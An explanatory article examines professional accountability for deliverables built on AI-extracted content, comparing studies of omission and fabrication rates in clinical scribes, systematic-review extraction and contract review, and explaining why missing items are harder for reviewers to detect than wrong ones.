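# Professional responsibility for work built on AI-extracted content

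## From reading the sources to reviewing what a tool took from them

AI extraction is the use of artificial intelligence software to pull the information a professional needs from documents, recordings or data. Doctors use it to draft notes from conversations with patients, researchers to collect results from published trials, lawyers to find clauses in contracts, and consultants to summarize a client's files. A qualified person then reviews the output, corrects it and signs the finished document. Often that person has not read all the source material, and some of the software's mistakes are omissions, which don't show in the output.

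### The chain from source to signature

This kind of work starts from source material, meaning the documents, recordings or data that the finished work has to reflect. Extraction means picking out the items that matter for a purpose, whether as filled fields, a list or a summary. Synthesis means weighing those items together to reach the conclusion that a client, patient or court relies on. The deliverable is the finished document that someone signs or sends.

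Suppose a solicitor is advising a tenant who wants to leave an office early. She reads the lease, its amendments and some years of letters, and notes the date on which the tenant may leave, the notice period, and a letter in which the landlord waived a penalty. So far she is extracting. When she concludes from these that the tenant can leave in June and pay nothing, she is synthesising, and her letter of advice is the deliverable. If the landlord's letter is missing from her notes, the advice will be wrong even though everything it says about the lease is correct. Such an item is material, meaning that its absence could change a decision somebody bases on the deliverable.

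Professionals delegated extraction long before AI. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a study in orthopaedics, describes the standard practice as medical students extracting the data and a more senior author verifying them. AI tools now do the student's part, and the professional who prepares the deliverable reviews their output. An important difference is that the student had read the papers, so the senior author could ask what else was in them. When a tool does the extraction, it is possible that no one on the team has read the sources in full.

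Most current tools for this work use a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains that such a model repeatedly predicts and appends a likely continuation of the text until it reaches a stopping condition, and that both the source text and the instructions about the desired output shape its predictions. Because developers optimise these models for plausible and coherent text, a draft may read smoothly even where its content needs correction.

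### Four settings

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* evaluates a product in which the clinician starts the recording, the app sends it to a remote server when the visit ends, and software there transcribes it and drafts the note from the transcript. Kuhn stresses that each stage works only from the output of the stage before, so a finding that the clinician saw but never mentioned may not reach the note. The clinician sees the draft and sometimes the transcript. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* includes, among its questions for buyers, whether the user can review the transcript. The clinician was also in the room and can, for a while, check the draft against memory.

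In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England advises that an organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. There are good privacy reasons for deleting them, but a colleague who later suspects a gap in the note then has nothing to compare it with. Kuhn notes that some vendors and health systems retain recordings, transcripts or drafts outside the clinical record.

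Data extraction for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence on a question by a method fixed in advance, means copying results from published studies into standard tables. Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes two usual methods, in which either two investigators extract independently or one extracts and another verifies. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in health care, requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently. A tool can be used in either arrangement. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested AI as a replacement for one of two extractors, so one person still reads every article. In the workflow that Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) studied in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted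 Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, the model extracts first and a person verifies, so the person starts from a completed table. In both cases the reviewer can still consult the articles. Some tools also show the reviewer the relevant passage, such as the platform presented in *EviStreams* (2026), which pairs every extracted value with the verbatim quotation it came from.

Lawyers reviewing contracts before an acquisition look for terms that could change the price or stop the deal, such as a clause that lets a major customer leave if the company changes hands. They typically work from a table of clauses or a short summary of each contract produced by the tool. The contracts normally remain available in the data room, the online archive that a seller opens to the buyer's advisers, but there may be thousands of them, and lawyers use the tool to save the time it would take to read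 them. According to a 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles for lawyers and accountants, software that compares two drafts can mark that a liability cap has changed but fail to convey what the change means commercially.

A consultant's report may draw on interviews, accounts, market studies and the client's own files. The tool summarizes these, often in several rounds, so the reviewer reads prose several steps removed from the originals. The Mondaq commentary describes a similar sequence in legal, tax and accountancy work, in which an AI-assisted technical note becomes a summary for internal review, then a version in the client's language, then a board paper. Assumptions and caveats can drop out along the way even if the software works as intended at every step. The originals are probably still in a project folder, but the person finishing the board paper is working from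 the previous version, which doesn't include caveats lost in earlier ones.

Such tools are now common, although surveys tend to count AI use of every kind. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28% to generate chart summaries. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals running Epic, the country's largest electronic health record system, had adopted ambient scribes as of June 2025. That figure probably overstates daily use, because it includes every hospital whose parent system had adopted a scribe or was still installing one. The State Bar of Texas, in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled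 since 2024* (2026), found that 62% of attorneys used AI, up from 30% two years earlier, most commonly for legal research.

### Omissions, fabrications and recall

An omission is something in the source material that the document's purpose requires but the output leaves out, such as the landlord's letter in the tenant's case. A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is a statement in the output that the source material does not support, such as a notice period found nowhere in the tenant's lease. Medical writers often speak of errors of omission and commission instead. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* counts both added content and misread context as errors of commission.

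Whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on the document's purpose, since any summary leaves out most of its source. A patient's remark about a holiday is irrelevant in most clinical notes but essential in one about a suspected tropical infection. Comparing the lengths of two texts, or even listing everything that one has and the other lacks, is therefore not enough to identify an omission, because somebody has to decide what the document is for.

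Once that decision is made, researchers can measure how complete an extraction is. The usual measure is recall, the share of the items that should have been extracted that actually were:

recall = required items extracted ÷ required items in the source material

The companion measure, precision, is the share of extracted items that are correct. Suppose that 40 of a company's contracts restrict a change of ownership, and that a tool lists 36 of them and nothing else. Precision is 36 out of 36, or 100%. Recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%. A lawyer who opens all 36 contracts on the list will find no mistake in it, because the list gives her no reason to open the four that are missing. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a test of language models on data extraction for meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of several studies' results), reports a similar pattern of high precision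 and poor recall.

Recall is difficult to calculate because its denominator is the number of required items in the source, which the output does not show. Researchers obtain this number by having people do the extraction separately. Helms Andersen and colleagues compared two AI tools with data that people had extracted twice from 30 articles. In the orthopaedic study, two medical students extracted the data in parallel without seeing each other's entries, settled their disagreements, and passed the result to a surgical resident for checking. Recall is still measured only against what those people found, so an item they all overlooked does not count against the tool. Firms ordinarily have no such reference list, since a firm that had already made one would have little use for the tool's extraction.

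Recall also gives every item the same weight. Missing four contracts for office plants and missing four with the company's largest customers both produce a recall of 90%, but only the missing customer contracts are likely to affect the sale. Recall is therefore a much better guide to a tool's general performance than to whether a particular deliverable is safe to rely on.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

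Organisations that use these tools commonly assure people that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the automated process. The phrase covers three different situations: a person could intervene, a person checked, or a person is accountable for the result.

A person's ability to intervene depends on the design of the product and the workflow. NHS England suggests asking suppliers whether the user can edit the final output and manually control what goes into other systems. Even if a product allows both, the user may never edit the output.

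NHS England expects the user to check the scribe's notes every time, within a period that allows a meaningful review, but it is not easy to establish afterwards that a particular note was checked. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by a medical billing analyst, cites a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which clinicians signed nearly 15% of AI-drafted notes without any edits. Some of those clinicians may have read the note closely and found it correct, while others may have barely looked, and the record would be the same. Checks also vary in thoroughness. Comparing a draft line by line with the transcript takes far more work than reading it for anything odd.

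Rules determine who is responsible for the result, and that responsibility holds whether or not anyone checked it. NHS England makes the user of an AI scribe responsible and accountable for what enters the record. For evidence reviews, Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, hold review authors accountable for content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI, and ask them to declare its use in data extraction. They also call for human oversight, starting when review authors consider whether to use a tool, before there is any output to examine. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* takes the same position on English legal practice, where lawyers and firms remain responsible for what they file and advise, whatever produced the first draft.

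A partner in a consulting firm can easily have full power to alter a report and full responsibility for it even though nobody has compared it with the 300 documents behind it. The firm could still truthfully tell its client that a human was in the loop.

The value of that assurance depends on the answers to three questions. Can a reviewer notice an omission when the output shows no sign of it and the sources may be too long to read or already deleted? Does someone who has read only the extracted items know enough about the material to synthesise it, which includes noticing that an expected item is missing? Who should answer for an omission that reaches the client, patient or court undetected: the professional who signed the work, the organisation that chose the tool and set the time for review, or the supplier that built the tool?

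## What counts as an omission, and how often tools leave things out

A reviewer's chance of noticing an omission depends partly on how many there are, and counting omissions requires first defining them. People can reasonably disagree about what a source contains, what a document must include to serve its purpose, and even whether the output leaves it out. Researchers who answer these questions differently report very different omission rates for similar tools.

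### Purpose and materiality

In his February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!*, Ehud Reiter argues that deciding what a summary needs takes knowledge of the field and of what matters to the reader. He gives the example of a patient who tells his doctor that he feels hot all the time. A summary that leaves out this remark could lead to a misdiagnosis. But content that the summary's purpose doesn't require may even make the text less useful. A translation, by contrast, normally has to carry over everything in the original.

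Omissions also differ in materiality, since a document can lack a required item without changing anyone's decision. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) and a companion paper, *One note in three*, use a written scale for errors in clinical notes. An error is critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it degrades the record without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. Two AI models that graded the same details without the scale agreed little more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, using the scale on a larger set of details, reached 0.66. Two clinicians later graded 32 findings between them, matching the models' grade on 25 and never differing by more than one grade. These results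 suggest that people can judge importance fairly consistently when they have a written standard.

### Hard cases

Losing a caveat can be both an omission and a fabrication. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. The note leaves out the clinician's doubt and so claims more than the source supports. The companion paper classes similar cases as wrong output, such as a note that recorded an electrocardiogram as performed when reception had still to arrange it. A reviewer who has the transcript can check such sentences against it. If a summary of a study reports every result correctly but drops the paragraph on the study's limitations, the loss is purely an omission, because no sentence in the summary is false.

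Leaving out a negative finding is an omission when the document has to show that somebody ruled something out. If a patient with back pain tells a doctor they have no numbness or bladder trouble, the doctor has a reason not to order an urgent scan. If the note leaves out the patient's answer, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone asked. In one consultation in *One note in three*, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Contract tables have the same problem when a blank cell can mean either that the contract has no such clause or that the tool failed to find it.

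A fact can also be missing from the section where it belongs but present in another. Evaluators disagree about whether this counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues mention a widely used annotation scheme that marks a fact as omitted if it isn't in the required place, but their own reviewing models accepted a mention anywhere in the note. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at Suki, a company that sells a scribe, treats the misplaced copy as redundant if the content is also in the right section, and otherwise counts an omission from the right section. Which rule is sensible depends on how people use the document. A nurse who looks only at the allergy field won't see a penicillin reaction described in the patient's history, but the reader of a one-page letter will probably see everything in it.

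Kuhn points out that a scribe's note may also miss findings that nobody said aloud. Such a note may include everything in the recording and still omit part of the consultation it is supposed to record. No improvement in extraction could prevent that omission, though recording more of the consultation might. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

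### Complete, fragmentary and restated omissions

To test whether AI models can find missing facts, Fox and colleagues removed one known fact from each of a set of notes they had checked against transcripts. They graded each result by how much of the fact remained.

Suppose a note lists a penicillin allergy under "Allergies" and also mentions in the plan that the doctor avoided penicillin because of a past reaction. A complete removal takes out every trace of the allergy. A fragment trace leaves part of the statement or nearby text, such as "reaction in childhood" with no drug attached. A restatement trace leaves a second, independent mention, so the allergy list loses its entry but the sentence in the plan remains. The test set contains 150 complete removals, 86 fragment traces and 57 restatement traces.

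These grades matter because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. In the checked notes, 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) appeared in more than one place, as did 52% of the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. This made it difficult to remove a fact entirely. Only 71 of 126 attempts at full removal passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally, compared with 114 of 151 attempts at partial removal.

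Fox and colleagues infer that a test made only of complete removals covers an unusual part of the problem. That may be right, but their figures come from editing finished notes. A scribe that fails to pick up a fact may never write it anywhere, so the proportions in the test set don't show how often each grade occurs in practice.

The grades also affect how easily a reviewer can spot an omission. A leftover fragment can prompt the reviewer to check, since a reaction listed without a drug looks odd. If the missing fact is repeated elsewhere in the note, its loss does less harm to someone who reads all of it, but the gap is harder to find because a search for the fact succeeds. In one test note, for example, the concluding impression still cites an examination finding that is missing from the examination section.

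### Rates in clinical notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians who used an AI scribe in ordinary practice in July and August 2024 assessed some of their own draft notes. An omission was information missing from the draft that the physicians would have included had they written or dictated the note themselves. They reported omissions in 64 of the 356 notes (18%) and hallucinations, meaning things the scribe had made up, in 41 (11.5%). In another 33 (9.3%), the draft wrongly included or misattributed something that people had really discussed.

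The physicians also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but usually milder. Of the 64 omissions, 7 received a 4 or 5, compared with 9 of the 41 hallucinations. The serious omissions included a CT scan that the clinician had discussed and a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes under more controlled conditions. They turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, and a researcher and a medical resident read each script aloud to a scribe. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them, which two reviewers classified. Omissions made up 55 of the 66 errors by one product (83%) and 33 of the 61 by the other (54%), or about 2.5 and 1.5 omissions per note. The paper was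 submitted in August 2024, so the tools are at least two years old.

Newer tools still make such errors. For *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three deployed scribes, mostly in August 2026 and partly in June, and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of clinicians with actor patients, simulated US visits, and 40 scenarios written by the team. An AI model searched every note 12 times, mostly for one known kind of error at a time. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) had at least one.

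That headline figure covers errors of every kind, including names, sexes and dates that the scribes made up because the researchers gave them no patient record. Without those made-up details, the figure falls to 24.8%. Omissions accounted for 143 of the 618 findings, and 15.4% of the notes had at least one.

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication, with details omitted from some notes and invented in others. Another group involved only one scribe product, which left out a diagnosis the clinician had spoken in 22 consultations. One of its notes included the advice for gastroenteritis but never mentioned the condition. The omission occurred with both of the product's note templates, which suggests that the way it structures notes is the cause. A regular gap like this is better for reviewers than a random one because they can learn to look for it.

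Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools and so stands to gain if buyers worry about unmeasured errors. They disclosed this, used none of their company's products for the measurements, and published their prompts and findings. They also had a clinician from outside the study check a sample of 12 findings, all of which she upheld. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21. These samples are small and test only whether the reported errors are real, and the study doesn't count errors that the models never proposed.

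### Comparison with people's notes

A tool's omission rate is little help in judging whether it makes records worse unless one also knows what people leave out. Researchers in the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. According to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026), the gap was widest in a case of low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Among the ten qualities scored, the AI notes fell furthest behind in thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale.

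This is consistent with scribes leaving things out, but a thoroughness score is a rater's impression and can't be converted into a number of missing facts. The conditions were also fairly difficult for the software. Federal Practitioner, a publication for US federal clinicians, reports that two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask, and that the gaps were wider in the noisy and masked cases. The clinicians were writing outside a normal working day.

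An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the opposite. It compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment, using a similar quality scale. The AI notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and the clinicians' notes 3.94, though the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate. The sample is small, but the clinicians wrote their notes in the course of their work, and those are the kind of notes a scribe replaces.

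Clinicians also leave things out. Gupta and colleagues had clinicians compare 40 expert-written notes from a public research collection with the conversations behind them. Every note lacked at least one fact it should have included, and 368 of the 2,062 facts they checked (17.8%) were wholly or partly missing. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 reference notes from two such collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the UK collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies of all grades. These results weaken any claim that a clinician's signature on their own note ever guaranteed that the note was complete. They are also a problem for researchers who use such notes to measure a tool's recall.

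### Rates in data extraction and summaries

Omissions are easier to count in structured extraction, because the table specifies in advance what the tool should find. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, repeated a review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer with Nested Knowledge, an AI-assisted platform for systematic reviews. A person checked the extracted items against the table from the original review, which people had done without AI. On average, 72.9% of items were correct, 13.4% incorrect, 5.3% incomplete and 7.9% missing, and the platform fabricated nothing. The missing share ranged from 1.3% to 14.1% across articles. By data type, it was highest for patients' characteristics, averaging 17.9%.

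So a tool that fabricated nothing still left out about one item in thirteen. Whole articles can also go missing before extraction begins. When Wang-Silvanto and colleagues used the platform to choose which articles to include, it identified 17 of the 61 that the original review had used. The platform had no function designed for this at the time, so the researchers improvised by keeping only articles in which it found every required element. The low figure therefore shows the danger of that workaround more than the quality of current screening tools. The platform's developer has also revised the extraction feature since the study.

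For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Hilke Schellmann and colleagues asked four chatbots to summarise local government meetings and compared the results with human-written summaries. At about 200 words, all but one of the chatbots outperformed the people. At about 500 words, the chatbots included only around half of the facts in the human versions. Writing one of these longer summaries took a person three or four hours and a chatbot about a minute. The models, which included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old. The missing facts were ones the human summarisers had chosen to include, and another journalist might have left some of them out.

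Most published measurements of how often AI tools omit content come from medicine. Reiter mentions a company that considers omissions the biggest problem in its legal use of AI, but the only papers he knows of that claim omissions outnumber hallucinations are medical. He also searched the papers from a leading 2025 language technology conference and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

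### Why the rates differ

Reported omission rates range from 3.45% to nearly 100%. The lowest comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, affiliated with a scribe vendor, which Fox and colleagues describe as the largest sentence-by-sentence annotation of AI-written notes. Much of the variation arises because the rates are percentages of different things.

| Study | Tools tested | How omissions were identified | Omission figure |
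|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues | AI-written notes, published 2025 | 50 doctors annotating sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | Nested Knowledge, published August 2026 | Comparison with a review done by people | 7.9% of data items |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | AI models told to refute doubtful findings | 15.4% of notes; 23.1% of findings |
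| Taylor and colleagues | One scribe, July–August 2024 | Physicians assessing their own notes | 18% of notes |
| CJR | Four chatbots, 2025 | Comparison with human summaries | About half of the facts, in long summaries |
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes, by August 2024 | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | 54% and 83% of errors |

Omissions will usually be a low percentage of transcript sentences, because much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note. In a conversation of 200 sentences, 3.45% is still about seven sentences with something missing. Omissions can also be a high percentage of errors even for a good tool. If a developer removed every fabrication but no omissions, the notes would improve, yet omissions would make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

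The percentage of notes with at least one omission is easier to grasp, but it counts a note with one gap the same as a note with ten, and under a strict enough standard nearly every note has a gap. Gupta and colleagues applied AI judges to 1,446 production notes and found at least one omission in 97% of them. A figure that high can't distinguish good notes from bad, so they also measured the share of facts missing from each note. According to the AI judges, notes that clinicians had given the top rating still lacked about 21% of the facts. The clinicians either didn't notice that these facts were missing or, as seems likely for many of the facts, didn't mind.

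The number of errors a review finds depends on the threshold for reporting one. Fox and colleagues took 115 of their 565 notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same AI model review the candidates under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, however minor. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, and the share of notes with a reportable error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. These figures include every type of error, not only omissions. The notes and transcripts were identical, so the whole change came from the instruction.

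The choice of reviewer had a smaller but still considerable effect. A model from another developer, given the same strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as the first model.

There is no neutral list of errors to show which of these figures is correct. The two clinicians who checked the census also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the strict count is too low. However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they were shown, and people who are asked to confirm a possible error may tend to agree.

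Omission counts are especially sensitive to the threshold. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a fact should have been in the note is a matter of judgement, so a reviewer told to reject anything arguable will reject many claims of omission. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the candidate fabrications and only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. If it had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. The lower figure for 2026 (23.1%, against 54% and 83% in 2024) therefore does not show that scribes now leave out less.

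Rates based on clinicians' reviews have a different weakness, because they count only the omissions the clinicians noticed. Taylor and colleagues' physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, from their own knowledge of it, and the researchers did not have the drafts compared with transcripts. A note missing only details that the physician had also forgotten would have been counted as complete. The 18% is therefore best read as a minimum for that tool and those physicians' standards. Fox and colleagues found a similar rate, 15.4%, but their method has other blind spots, so the agreement doesn't confirm either number.

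In a vendor study they cite, the measured error rate depended heavily on who checked: clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of that gap may be over-reporting by the software. To measure how many omissions reviewers miss, researchers need notes whose omissions are already known.

Suppliers can quote a rate without explaining how they counted, which makes it difficult for an organisation to choose a tool. NHS England requires adopters of ambient scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions but, as Fox and colleagues point out, sets no standard for producing one. They cite a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information. The vendor had counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical, which a buyer could not have known from the number.

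## Checking for what is missing and checking for what is wrong

Whatever a tool's omission rate, the reviewer needs to check whether the statements in a particular document are correct and whether anything material is missing. Checking for omissions takes a different kind of work from checking for errors.

### Looking up a statement and searching for a gap

Suppose the tenant's solicitor doubts the notice period in her notes. She can check it against the notice clause in the lease without reading the rest of the file. To confirm that her notes lack nothing, she would have to read the lease, every amendment and every letter, and check whether the advice needs each passage and whether the notes contain it. If she leaves ten letters unread, one of them may contain the landlord's waiver.

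A reviewer can confirm that a source supports a statement by finding one supporting passage. "Nothing is missing" is a claim about every passage in the source, so the reviewer can confirm it only by comparing the extracted content with the whole source or with a reliable list of what should be there. One missing item is enough to refute it, but a reviewer who quickly finds an omission may still be unable to show that there are no others.

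Reiter describes the same split in how researchers evaluate generated text. They usually look for hallucinations by dividing the text into claims and checking each one, but for omissions they need a list of required content or an expert's judgement. Auditors also treat the two questions separately. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, distinguishes "occurrence", whether the recorded transactions happened, from "completeness", whether the accounts record every transaction they should. aCOWtancy's *Payables*, a set of notes for accountancy students, calls completeness harder to test because the auditor is looking for something that nobody recorded. For unpaid bills, it recommends starting from suppliers' statements and tracing them to the client's list.

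Some statements also take a full search to check, such as "The lease contains no right to renew", which is a claim about the whole lease. A sentence with no reference to its source can be slow to check too, because the reviewer has to find the supporting passage and must look everywhere before concluding that there isn't one. Tools that attach a quotation to each extracted value remove most of this work, but they provide no quotation for values they didn't extract.

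### The verification dilemma

This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who uses an extraction tool to save time. The argument runs as follows:

1. A full check, which compares the output with the whole source, repeats the extraction.
2. A partial check cannot establish that the output is complete.
3. The reviewer therefore gives up either the time the tool saved or the assurance that nothing is missing.

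The argument is strong for a consultant with 300 client files, but each premise is weaker in some other settings.

Whether a full check repeats the work the tool saved depends on which part of that work took the most time. If lawyers spend most of a contract review reading, a full check uses up nearly all the time the tool saved. A doctor with an AI scribe has already heard the consultation, and comparing a short transcript with the note may take less time than writing the note would have. When the source is a one-page letter, the reviewer can read all of it and lose almost no time. Checking is not always easier than doing the work, though. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims are easy to detect because they conflict with arithmetic or cited evidence, while detecting others takes essentially the same expertise as answering the question correctly.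 Deciding whether the tool missed anything important in a file seems closer to the harder kind.

A list of required items makes omissions easier to find, because the reviewer can check each item instead of searching for gaps. On a structured form, an empty allergy field is visible. If the seller's index lists 412 contracts and the tool's table has 409 rows, three are missing, and comparing the names will identify them. But such lists cover only what somebody anticipated. A standard checklist for leases would include the rent, the term and the notice period, but probably not a letter waiving a penalty. A filled-in field can also be incomplete, as when a medication list has four of a patient's five drugs.

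A partial check falls short of proof but still provides some evidence. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much. In their model, a document with *n* claims is either sound or contains *f* false ones, and a reviewer checks *b* claims chosen at random. The probability that a flawed document passes is

q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If *p* is the probability, before any check, that the document is sound, the probability after a clean check is

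p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a document is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims, and a reviewer checks five claims at random and finds no errors. If the document has 10 claims, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If it has 80, the probability rises only to 53%, because a sample of five will usually miss both errors. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check 7 of the 10 claims or 53 of the 80.

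Bańka and Chudziak's model covers false claims, and it assumes that the reviewer judges every sampled claim correctly. Omissions are harder to find, because a sample of the output cannot contain what the output left out. The reviewer has to sample the source instead, where most passages may contain nothing the document needs.

The same model helps to show how much assurance is enough. If accepting a sound document brings a benefit V, and accepting a flawed one causes a loss L, acceptance makes sense when the probability of soundness is at least L ÷ (V + L). If the loss is nine times the benefit, that threshold is 90%. It might be far lower for an internal briefing. The dilemma is therefore better understood as a trade-off, since more assurance uses up more of the time saved. Any comparison with unaided work should also allow for what people left out when they read everything and wrote their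 own documents.

### Why a reviewer can question only what somebody has named

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, state the asymmetry more exactly. They imagine a reviewer who can ask a perfect adviser whether any named item belongs on a list. The reviewer can find every wrong item in a draft list by asking about each item once. But to ask about a missing item, the reviewer must first think of it, which is the task drafting was supposed to complete. Two different correct lists could agree on every item in the draft and differ only in what it lacks. The adviser's answers about the draft would then be the same for both, so the reviewer couldn't tell from them what was missing.

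The reviewer could get around this either by asking about every possible candidate, which amounts to a full check, or by having independent evidence of coverage, such as a known total. A total alone shows that something is missing but not what. Chen and colleagues say that their argument rules out certifying that there are no omissions, but doesn't rule out noticing one.

They then tested how well language models review lists, using 240 vocabulary tasks. Each task gave a definition, an example and a proposed list of words with that meaning. The researchers prepared three versions of each list, one correct, one with two wrong words added and one with two valid words removed, and asked the model what it would remove or add. Two smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the inserted words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter model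 recovered 37.5% of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to the average correct list, compared with about one for the smaller models.

Lists of synonyms have uncertain boundaries, and these reviewers had no source in which to look for the missing words. A second test removed both difficulties by using a definite rule, such as "contains a double letter", and showing the reviewer all 15 candidate words. The reviewer, a more capable OpenAI model called GPT-5.1, caught 94% of insertions and 64% of omissions, a far more balanced result than in the first test. But it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues estimated its real detection at 30 percentage points for insertions and 9 for omissions, and the omission figure was not statistically distinguishable from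 zero.

Scanning 15 words would have been enough, so this was a failure to carry out the search rather than a logical limit. Fox and colleagues cite a related result from AbsenceBench, a test that gives models both an original document and an edited version. The models found insertions reliably, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deletions. The suggested cause is that these models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no text to relate.

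These results may not apply to people. In one experiment that Fox and colleagues mention, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. The results may also be too pessimistic about newer models. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason step by step, its score for compiling rule-based lists, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.67 to 0.98. But the test involved compiling lists rather than reviewing them. Reasoning step by step also did not help GPT-5.1 write software tests, where no simple rule determines what to include, and simple rules rarely determine whether a clause matters to a client.

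They also found that Qwen models of different sizes scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rule-based task when judging words one at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when listing the correct words themselves. At least for these models, judging supplied candidates is easier than compiling a list, which counts against the claim that a full check repeats the whole extraction.

When reviewers are better at finding insertions than omissions, each round of review removes wrong items but leaves most omissions in place. Precision rises, recall hardly changes, and omissions make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that produced school test questions, where models wrote the answer keys and then criticised them. Among the failed questions that required a full list of acceptable answers, an automated grader attributed 316 errors to missing answers and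 33 to wrong ones. Wrong answers became less common from one round of review to the next, while missing answers became more common. The ratio of roughly ten to one is only a rough indication, however, because the grader was unreliable and upheld only a quarter of its failing verdicts when it regraded such questions.

### How high the catch rate has to be

An invented example shows what a reviewer would have to achieve. A source contains 100 material items, and the tool has a recall of 95%, so it misses five on average. The reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is the share of those gaps that the reviewer notices and fills. The expected number of items still missing is

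100 × 0.05 × (1 − d)

and, if the tool and the reviewer miss each item independently of the others, the chance that the deliverable is complete is

(1 − 0.05(1 − d))^100

| Catch rate (d) | Expected items still missing | Chance of a complete deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a reviewer finds half of the gaps, about 92% of the deliverables will still lack something material. For a 90% chance of completeness, the reviewer has to find about 98% of the gaps. With a better tool that has 99% recall, the reviewer would still need to find about 89% of them.

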